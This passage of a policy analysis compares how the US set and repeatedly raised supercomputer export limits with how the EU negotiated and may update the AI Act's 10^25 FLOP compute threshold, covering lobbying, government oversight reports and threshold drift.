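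Officials may also have been sensibly weighing costs. *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando's later analysis of the same American list, found that pressure from interest groups itself responded to costs and benefits. Lobbying is therefore likely to be heaviest where a listing would be most expensive, so a correlation can't show whether officials were responding to the lobbyists or to the expense.

A legitimate weighing of cost is a less convincing explanation for the EU's lists because of the law behind them. Cost isn't a criterion for the candidate list, and at the next stage ECHA is supposed to favour chemicals with wide use or high volumes. Yet Coria and colleagues found that 36 of the 86 chemicals on the authorisation list had no registered maker or importer. Preventing regrettable substitution could justify some of those entries, but weighing the cost of losing a chemical can't explain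 why so many of the listed chemicals apparently weren't being used in Europe.

A stronger test would follow equally hazardous and well-studied chemicals over time and record when each country's last producer closed. If governments became more willing to nominate a chemical soon after such a closure, missing data and workload could hardly explain the change.

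## Supercomputer export limits: an earlier threshold based on computing power

A numerical threshold doesn't depend on nominations, but someone has to keep it up to date, as the United States had to do with its export limits on fast computers. From the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to certain countries, and within ten years presidents had raised the limit almost a thousandfold. Officials said ordinary hardware had made the old limits unenforceable, while critics attributed the increases to lobbying by the computer industry.

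### What the limit was for

Fast computers help engineers design aircraft, track submarines, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions. Simulation worried officials most, because a country that can simulate a bomb can improve it without a test that others would detect. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress's research service, explains that such simulations rely on data from real tests. A fast computer therefore helps an established nuclear power more than a beginner, who can design a simple bomb on a personal computer. A 1998 Department of Energy study concluded that China's programme had the most to gain.

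The law measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This is a computer's maximum theoretical speed, which depends mainly on the processor's clock speed. It leaves out how quickly data moves from memory or between processors, which often determines how long a calculation takes. In 2006 the United States switched to adjusted peak performance, which counts only additions and multiplications of high-precision numbers (64 bits or longer) and is measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. This is also a peak rate, so it doesn't show how well a machine would handle a particular problem.

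From 1996 the limit depended on which of four tiers the buyer's country was in. Exports to Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to Tier 2, which included most of Latin America and South-East Asia, needed one only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and had lower limits for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy practically nothing. The president could change these limits without a vote in Congress, on the advice of the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy.

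### From 195 to 190,000

The table gives the general limit up to 1994 and the Tier 3 limit after that. Most of the figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) confirms the date of the January 2001 change. Industry's position in the early years comes from Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). For 1999 and 2001, the last column gives the industry's general position.

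| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Official reason | Industry's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Faster machines | Pleased at first, but workstation makers soon found it too low |
| September 1993 | 2,000 | To let US makers compete with foreign ones | Lobbied for the change and praised it |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and uses | Wanted looser controls |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Changing technology, and different risks in different countries | Said controls were costing sales |
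| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military (from early 2000) | Rapid technical change and wide availability | Warned that foreign rivals would take the sales |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Mass-market chips due within six months | Supplied the chip forecasts |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor machines due in early 2001 | Supplied the chip forecasts |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Power that buyers could soon get by linking machines | Wanted higher limits or an end to MTOPS |
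| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers due in early 2002 | Asked for the change in a letter |
| February 2006 | New limit in weighted teraflops | A more accurate formula that is easier to calculate | Reportedly helped devise the formula |

The limit fell only once, in 1994, and accounts differ on why. Johnston attributes the cut to lobbying by the US arms control agency, while McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Japan, the other main producer, had protested against the 1993 increase and would not accept a limit above 1,500 MTOPS. Neither explanation involves new evidence about what a computer at that level could do.

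### The duty to justify a change

In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained American supercomputers, without an export licence, for a nuclear weapons laboratory. The manufacturer, Silicon Graphics, said Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science. Similar reports about China followed. Congress tightened the export controls that autumn over the objections of the computer industry and the White House, which had at first threatened a veto.

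The new rules were part of the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998. Exporters had to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of the four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. To raise this notification level, the president had to send Congress a report covering whether other countries could supply machines up to the new level, all the military uses of such machines, and how those uses would affect US national security.

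A new notification level took effect only after a waiting period. The wait was six months at first and 60 days by January 2001, according to *High Performance Computer Export*, a Commerce Department notice. But presidents could raise the licensing limit immediately.

Advance notice stopped some sales. Westin (2001) told the Senate in *Export Controls* that exporters sent 3,764 notifications between February 1998 and September 2000. The Commerce Department asked for a licence application in 204 of these cases, and 165 of the applications didn't lead to a licence, some because of concerns about the buyer and some because the paperwork was incomplete. In January 2001 President Clinton set both the notification level and the licensing limit at 85,000 MTOPS, so the government no longer routinely received advance notice of sales below the licensing limit.

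### What the auditors found missing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the limits at least six times between 1998 and 2006. It found very little evidence of what foreign armed forces and weapons laboratories could do with the computers that each change released, or of how much that would threaten the United States.

The 1996 limits relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. The study concluded that nobody would be able to control the spread of computers up to 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence behind that conclusion. The study was also supposed to assess how countries of concern could use the machines, but its main author said the government hadn't collected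 enough data. The Defense Department didn't assess the threat either because, according to a former official, nobody had asked it to. Commerce replied that computing power was a secondary consideration for many military projects, but when GAO asked for the research behind this claim, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study.

President Clinton sent the first report under the new law in July 1999. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's report discussed the importance of a strong US computer industry where it should have assessed the military threat. The president's report acknowledged that computers of every speed had significant military uses, so no limit could separate harmless computers from dangerous ones. The administration raised the limit because it considered the machines too widely available to control, but it never defined "widely available". The Defense Department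 said that makers would produce four- and eight-processor machines in the millions. However, an industry study the department itself had used forecast 2000 sales of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), published that December, was the harshest review and called the whole system ineffective. People had linked ordinary computers into clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. The president's August report discussed clusters without mentioning that they had passed the limit. It also covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on machines up to that limit. The full list was in a government-sponsored study, but officials chose to report on three of its ten categories.

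GAO recommended that a panel of experts assess the alternatives, including their costs and technical feasibility, and that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures the United States needed. It listed 12 ideas, such as counting processors, tying the limit to a ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers, and monitoring exported machines remotely. Most of them did not address clusters. The Commerce and Defense departments said they were already studying the problem but gave GAO no documents as evidence. GAO later recorded the recommendation for a panel as implemented.

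The next presidential report, in January 2001, did take clusters into account, the best sign that the duty to report improved the evidence. But it left out the effect on national security and most of the military uses. Westin noted that computers up to the new limit of 85,000 could run all but four of the 194 military applications in the government's own study. Five years later, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the new formula also did not fully meet the law's requirements.

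GAO could easily find such gaps because the law set three specific requirements for each report. British ministers who overrule their drug advisers don't have to meet any comparable standard. US presidents had little reason to fill the gaps, though, because a change could take effect even if the report was inadequate.

### Lobbying or ordinary hardware?

The evidence that lobbying influenced the threshold is strongest for the 2002 increase. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) traces that increase to a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers in early 2002. The president's report listed ten companies as producers, but when GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others saw no market for it. The Commerce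 Department hadn't studied foreign supply, because industry had made its case informally.

Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the figure of 190,000 on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. The United States also set this limit without the agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinates export controls. The other members kept their limit at 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage over their foreign competitors.

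Yet any government would have had to raise the limit a long way. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1992 limit a business would have needed a licence to ship an office PC to Moscow. Clusters also made control harder, because buyers could assemble them from parts that were not export-controlled. The State Department accepted that the 2002 justification had gaps, but argued that clusters had made control impossible.

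GAO wasn't entirely consistent about clusters. In 2000 it argued that they made the limits ineffective. In 2002 it objected that the higher limit would give countries of concern machines they had struggled to build themselves, and cited a Defense Department analysis finding that a cluster couldn't match a single fast computer. Both points can be true, since some problems are easier to split among many machines than others. But if clusters are a poor substitute, the old limits were more effective than GAO had suggested.

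By a rough calculation, faster processors explain only part of the rise in the civilian limit from 12,300 to 190,000 MTOPS. In 1999 officials based the limit on an upcoming server with eight Intel processors, each rated at 1,750 MTOPS. In 2002 they based it on a server with 32 processors, each rated at about 6,500. The processors were 3.7 times faster, which alone would have raised the limit to about 46,000. The rest of the increase came from choosing a server with four times as many processors. The government expected clusters to reach 85,000 MTOPS by the end of 2001, which could justify a limit that high, but the new limit was more than twice that.

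Ordinary hardware therefore explains why the limit rose and mostly explains how far it rose. Lobbying seems to explain much of the timing, and why the 2002 increase went beyond what the hardware required. The industry probably had less at stake than it suggested. Only 6% of US exports of these computers went to Tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15.

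### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the old export limit, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP uses an easily calculated figure as a proxy for danger, and that figure goes out of date. Ordinary computers became fast enough to exceed the export limit, and more AI models can exceed a fixed threshold as developers use more computation. The threshold may also miss capable models, because better training methods can make a newer model below it as capable as an older one above it.

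But MTOPS measured the speed of a single machine, so a buyer could get around the limit by linking several slower ones. Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, so splitting the work among smaller computers or running them for longer doesn't reduce it.

The export limit was meant to keep hardware from certain buyers, so it failed once they could get the same computing power another way. The EU threshold instead imposes duties such as testing on developers, who can still sell their models. Testing a model is useful even if a foreign rival already offers something similar. Wide availability is therefore a weaker reason to raise an AI threshold than it was to raise the export limit, though companies can complain in both cases about losing business to less regulated competitors.

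Evidence about AI models should also be easier to obtain than evidence about supercomputers was. American officials could tell little from a computer's speed about what a Chinese or Russian laboratory would do with it, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported machines. A developer or regulator can test directly whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, although the test can't show who will ask for it.

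## How the EU's computing threshold was set in 2023

Negotiators settled the EU's compute threshold in the last days of the talks on the AI Act. Documents from those talks show that the proposed figure fell from 10²⁶ FLOP on 28 November 2023 to 10²⁵ by 7 December, but they don't explain why. Nobody had to give reasons for the threshold, whereas from 1998 US presidents had to give Congress reasons when they raised the speed above which exporters reported computer sales.

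### Two starting positions without a number

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. The developer of an underlying model only had to cooperate with the companies that built products on it, as Kutterer explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The position extended some of the strict rules to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and left the details to an implementing act because governments increasingly disagreed about them. A developer could avoid the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

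Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, after ChatGPT had gained more than 100 million users. The text itself set out duties for developers of "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. Developers would have to test and analyse these models regardless of how customers used them. Neither Parliament's position nor the Council's contained a compute threshold.

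The threshold came out of the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on the final text of a law. After a session on 24 October 2023, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on stricter duties for only the most powerful models. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* reports that these duties would have fallen mostly on non-European companies, and that Parliament gave up its plan to treat all foundation models alike. Spain, which then held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member governments, presented a draft on 5 November.

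### Google's case against measuring size

Google had set out its objections in October, in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It opposed any tier that depended on computation, training data or number of users. Google argued that more computation goes with more ability only if the model's design, training method and data stay the same, and that developers change these constantly. Its example was Mistral 7B, a small French model that performed surprisingly well. It also thought user numbers were a poor guide because they fluctuate, nobody knows them before release, and a model with few users could still do great damage if those users made decisions in critical sectors.

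Google wanted regulators to test what a model can do rather than inspect how it was built. But it conceded that such tests were "still very nascent" and wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. A tier defined by capabilities could have stayed empty until people agreed on the tests, which would have suited Google because it had one of the most advanced models.

Google described two models trained with the same amount of computation, one carefully tested and the other not, and pointed out that they wouldn't be equally safe. This example weakens Google's case, because the threshold determines which developers have to test, and the duty to test is needed for models like the untested one. Google's complaint about hasty changes without proper assessment was stronger, because the Commission had published its impact assessment in 2021, before the negotiators thought of a separate tier for models.

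### France, Germany and Italy object

The governments of France, Germany and Italy went further than Google and opposed any second tier. At a meeting in November, Parliament's representatives reportedly left early because of demands to drop the rules on foundation models. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when they left the room, he would have given the law at most a 10% chance.

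France and Germany argued that the rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral, the French start-up that developed Mistral 7B. In *BigTech's efforts to derail the AI Act*, Bareis also describes pressure from Aleph Alpha, a German developer. Experts supported the rules in a letter to the German government on 28 November.

Italy, France and Germany argued in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests. There would be no penalties at first. They could be added only if developers repeatedly broke the code without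 correcting the problem, and only after an impact assessment.

The norms were untested, as they are in any first law on a subject. It's less clear why the three governments opposed a tier that would not have covered Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's existing models. They may have expected the companies' later models to fall under it. They may also have disliked the principle of regulating models, which would remain even if the threshold changed.

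The opposition of France, Germany and Italy mattered because they needed only one more country to block the Act in the Council. Approval required a qualified majority, which four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can prevent, and these three have nearly half. Parliament also had to approve the text, and it would hold its last pre-election session in April 2024, so the two sides had little time to agree. A technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

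### The draft of 28 November and the December deal

The next day the Spanish presidency sent the national ambassadors a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It put a model in the upper tier if it had "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model was presumed to have these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A model could also enter the tier through its reach alone, and its reach was presumed sufficient if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

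The Spanish presidency gave no reason for either number. It may have borrowed the first, 10²⁶ FLOP, from the executive order President Biden had signed four weeks earlier, which used the same figure as a trigger for reporting. In a footnote, the presidency planned to add a mention of model cards, apparently as a gesture to the three governments. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that they still didn't support the presidency's approach when the ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December.

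The final trilogue began on 6 December. By 7 December, the negotiators had a provisional agreement on models that included a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). They agreed on the rest of the Act on 8 December. The table compares the November draft with the final law. Article 51 of the law appears in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, and Annex XIII is in the European Union's full text (2024).

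| Point | Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that creates a presumption | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Enough to put a model in the tier, unless the developer shows it poses no systemic risk | One of the criteria in Annex XIII that the Commission weighs when it designates a model |
| How the Commission updates the compute threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |
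| Criteria for designating a model | Parameters or data, training cost, benchmarks | Parameters, data, computation, types of input and output, benchmarks, business users, end users |
| How the Commission updates those criteria | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Who must evaluate their models | All developers of general-purpose models | Only developers in the systemic-risk tier |
| Open-source models | Presidency asks governments whether they could accept an exemption | Exempt from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk |

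The lower compute threshold made the rule stricter, but moving the business-user trigger made it looser. Under the draft, a modest model with 10,000 business customers would have entered the tier automatically. Under the final Act, it enters only if the Commission designates it. Moving the trigger also made the tier depend less on risk and more on hazard, since training compute, unlike the number of users, doesn't indicate exposure.

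The draft was also less lenient towards the largest developers than its higher threshold made it look. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, may well have had 10,000 business users in the EU. It could also have met the definition of high-impact capabilities, because it was one of the most advanced models. But without a presumption based on computation, the Commission might have had to prove that GPT-4 met the definition, using tests that hardly existed.

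The final text was better for smaller developers than the draft. The draft required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, while the final Act requires this only for models above the threshold. Between November and December, the developer of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP therefore lost a duty, while the developer of one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gained several. The open-source exemption also helped companies such as Mistral, which had published the parameters of Mistral 7B.

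France, Germany and Italy lost on the main point, because the law has two tiers and binding duties. They got part of what they wanted on enforcement. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, a year after the duties began. The presidency's draft already contained versions of both provisions. Euractiv reports that the three countries received the deal coldly and that governments informally tried to influence the text during the technical work that followed.

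### Delegated acts as a concession to Parliament

The best-documented trade was over who could change the threshold later. The presidency preferred implementing acts, as governments usually do, but told the ambassadors that it would "need to consider making some concessions to the EP" (the European Parliament) to finish the negotiations.

It listed six powers over which the Council and Parliament disagreed, the second being the power to update the FLOP threshold. It still intended to insist on implementing acts for all six, but it asked governments which powers they considered critical, to find out where they would give way if they had to.

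Parliament got delegated acts for the threshold and the designation criteria. This gave it a veto over any new threshold, and governments lost their vote in committee before the Commission adopts one. The Council kept implementing acts for at least two other powers, approving codes of practice and setting the rules for regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new AI systems). The governments' answers to the presidency's question aren't public, so it's unclear whether they gave up their vote on the threshold willingly or in return for something else.

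The choice between the two kinds of act is about who should control a decision. Elected institutions can reasonably bargain over that without evidence about AI, as they did in this concession.

### How much computation 10²⁵ FLOP is

A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations, two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training software works out how to correct it. This gives a standard estimate:

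training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (16.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would need ten times as many parameters, ten times as many tokens, or a bit more than three times as many of each. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.)

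The Commission thought that GPT-4, and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This was an outside estimate, since neither company had published the figure. No model was publicly known to have passed 10²⁶. Mistral 7B, with about 7 billion parameters, was far below both figures. By the same formula, it would have needed roughly 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵.

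Training runs at the two thresholds also differ in cost. A few months after the deal, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million in rented chip time and one of 10²⁶ about $104 million. He assumed the newest chips, a fast low-precision number format, bulk discounts and 50% extra for failed runs and other problems. The Commission later estimated that a 10²⁵ run would cost tens of millions of euros. At either price, a well-funded start-up could afford a run at the lower threshold, but Clark thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on one run.

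### The Commission's explanation

The European Commission explained why a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was appropriate in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers dated 11 December 2023. It said the threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Gemini. Extra duties were reasonable, it argued, because nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough and they could pose systemic risks. The Commission called FLOP a first proxy and said it could later raise or lower the threshold.

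Officials were more guarded at a press briefing after the deal. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, they said the criterion was meant to include important generative models, but the negotiators hadn't discussed whether it covered existing ones. They added that "the rules were not written with certain companies in mind" and left companies to assess their own models.

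These statements are hard to reconcile with the written answer, which justifies the threshold by citing two existing models. Someone may have checked the number against known models without the negotiators debating it, or officials may not have wanted to say in public that a law applied to two particular companies.

The public documents also don't show who proposed 10²⁵, what they offered in return, or whether anyone compared the dangers of models above and below it. Kutterer notes that the Commission guided the agreement with proposals that were not publicly available. *Recital 111*, in the final Act's explanatory preamble, describes training computation as one approximation of a model's capabilities and calls for an initial threshold, but doesn't explain why it should be 10²⁵.

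### A fitted number or a reasonable first guess?

There is good evidence that negotiators chose the number to fit models they already knew. The Commission named those models, and the threshold fell tenfold in nine days with no published finding to explain the change. The new threshold also happened to cover no European developer at the time, which made it easier for the French and German governments to accept, even if they would have preferred no threshold at all.

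But the law's own definition called for something like this. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match the most advanced models, so the obvious way to set the threshold was to place it just below those models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* confirms that the aim is to single out the most advanced models as the technology develops. A threshold set this way measures a model's rank among its rivals rather than how much harm it could do.

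Computation was also a sensible thing to measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that it is currently the best metric for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and regulators can quantify it. Developers also know roughly how much computation they will use before training ends, so the duties can start before release. Heim and Koessler accept that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk and treat it as a first filter. The Act uses it similarly, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

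This is a better argument for measuring computation than for setting the threshold at 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have been just as easy to check, and nobody has published evidence that danger begins between the two. If the threshold had to be a power of ten that included GPT-4, 10²⁵ was the highest option. A negotiator fitting the law to OpenAI and a cautious scientist looking for a first proxy could therefore have chosen the same number, so we can't tell from the number which of them prevailed.

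The main choice was whether the upper tier should include models already in use or begin with the next generation. The Commission argued that nobody understood these models well enough, and the case for including them seems stronger. The tier's duties are largely testing and reporting, which are most useful when people don't yet know what a model can do. Regulators would also have learned very little from a tier that covered no known model. There was a case for waiting, since GPT-4 had been on sale for almost nine months and regulators had no experience of supervising such models. The choice was a judgement about how to act under uncertainty, and the Spanish presidency had proposed a different answer nine days earlier based on the same evidence.

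Bargaining very probably made the threshold stricter, even though Google had opposed using computation as a criterion at all and three of the EU's largest governments had opposed having a second tier. Parliament may have given up the automatic business-user trigger and evaluation duties for smaller models in return for a lower compute threshold. That would fit the changes between the two texts, but no public document confirms it.

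The lower threshold also meant that models would reach it sooner. Clark guessed that Mistral Large, released less than three months after the deal, had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* now describes the threshold as under review.

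## Updating the EU threshold: member states, the Commission and the scientific panel

In August 2026, when the Commission became able to enforce the duties attached to the 10²⁵ threshold, the figure was already more than two and a half years old. The Commission can now inspect models and restrict their access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). France had asked for a new figure in January 2025, and experts working for the Commission's research centre recommended a tenfold increase later that year. As of December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10²⁵.

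### What the law obliges the Commission to do

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission must therefore change a figure it knows is out of date, but it decides when a change is necessary. The article sets no deadline, unlike the law in Sweden's case over endocrine disruptors.

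The Act gives two examples of reasons to change the threshold, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but they support opposite changes. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, so more developers exceed any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the tier is meant for the few most advanced models. The phrase "state of the art" favours that reading of the tier, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

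Article 51(3) doesn't mention costs to companies or the regulator's workload. The Commission would be following the article if it raised the threshold because the leading models had advanced, but it would need a different justification to make the same change to reduce a French company's paperwork.

Legislators could have added the deadline that Article 51(3) lacks when they amended the AI Act in 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus" (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The Omnibus's preamble mainly cites delays with technical standards and national authorities. The amendments did not change the 10²⁵ threshold, and the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Omnibus does, however, require the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety laws by 2 August 2027.

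### Moving one model at a time

The Commission can designate a single model below the threshold only if it finds that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision but sets no fixed weights or pass mark, and having 10,000 business users satisfies only one of them.

It's less clear whether the Commission could designate a model without high-impact capabilities just because millions of people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law allows regulators to consider reach, meaning how many people use a model. It cites a passage in the Act's preamble under which a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the Act's binding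 definition describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, so a company would have a decent argument in court against a designation based on reach alone.

According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines require a provider that wants a model above the threshold removed from the tier to base its argument on what the model can do. This is awkward because the two weeks for notifying the Commission may begin before training does. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is hard to demonstrate anything about a model that doesn't exist yet, although the provider could compare it with similar models.

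If the threshold is too low, the provider of a harmless model has to rebut its classification as dangerous, whereas if the threshold is too high, the Commission has to notice a dangerous model and build a case for designating it.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the threshold. Suppose that better training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Nobody knows the real rate at the frontier, because the experiments that would measure it are too expensive, as Erben and colleagues point out. Meanwhile, the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the last column below assumes growth of 4.5 times a year.

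| Years after GPT-4 | FLOP needed to match GPT-4 | FLOP used for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |

After two years in this example, a developer can match GPT-4 with about half the computation that triggers the duties, while the largest model has used more than 40 times the threshold. The threshold can therefore miss models as capable as GPT-4, and it no longer singles out the leading ones. The last column is close to what happened. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, about two years after GPT-4, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

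There is also some sign of the other kind of drift. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but Epoch AI would have expected its test scores from a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it. That gap is within the method's average error of a factor of 2.2, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove it.

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP up to mid-2025, and couldn't rule out that another 22 also reached that level. It gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

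A higher threshold would also cover more models over time. In a separate projection, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, roughly as many as it had counted above 10²⁵ in mid-2025. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore delay the increase in covered models by about 18 months. Training computation growing 4.5 times a year would also take about 18 months to increase tenfold, but this agreement isn't very surprising because both estimates draw on Epoch AI's data.

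### From the French request to December 2026

France made its request in a paper dated 20 January 2025, which the news service MLex obtained. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that the government wanted a new threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties for model providers began to apply. The French paper was a contribution to a Commission plan to simplify EU rules, and it also called for a pause in new legislation, which would still have allowed a delegated act. At the time, the French economy ministry was trying to promote AI start-ups such as Mistral.

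By July, France and Germany were pushing to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In 2023 the two governments had opposed having an upper tier at all. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported updating the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Act already had one, so they presumably wanted something more workable.

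The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September 2025 at the European AI Board, where national representatives meet. It preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider simplification package that became the Omnibus. This was defensible because a delegated act is simpler than a new law and keeps the threshold out of unrelated bargaining. As a result, the Omnibus passed without the threshold in it.

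In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the year that included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It set aside other items, including the criteria for systemic risk. In April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. He described the issue as a test of how the EU would combine adaptable rules with legal predictability.

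There is no public sign that the Commission has adopted a new threshold since then. Even if it published a draft this month, the comment and objection periods would delay a new threshold until about April 2027 at the earliest.

### What the compute study recommended

The Commission's Joint Research Centre organised a pool of 15 outside experts in September 2024, before the French request. They worked until June 2025, and the centre published their six studies in October 2025, a month after the Board meeting. The studies don't represent the Commission's position.

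For their paper on compute, Erben and colleagues reviewed existing research and data and talked informally to employees of AI companies, which publish little about how they train models. They concluded that regulators should use training computation to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the lower threshold would cover more models than the regulator could evaluate thoroughly, including older ones that "likely do not pose systemic risks".

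The study's recommended threshold of 10²⁶ would meet its own target only briefly. It would have covered between two and ten models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, depending on how many of the eight models without estimates exceeded it. By the start of 2027 it would cover about 30. The study also suggests tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of it. With Grok-3 as the largest, that rule would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵, less than half the recommended figure.

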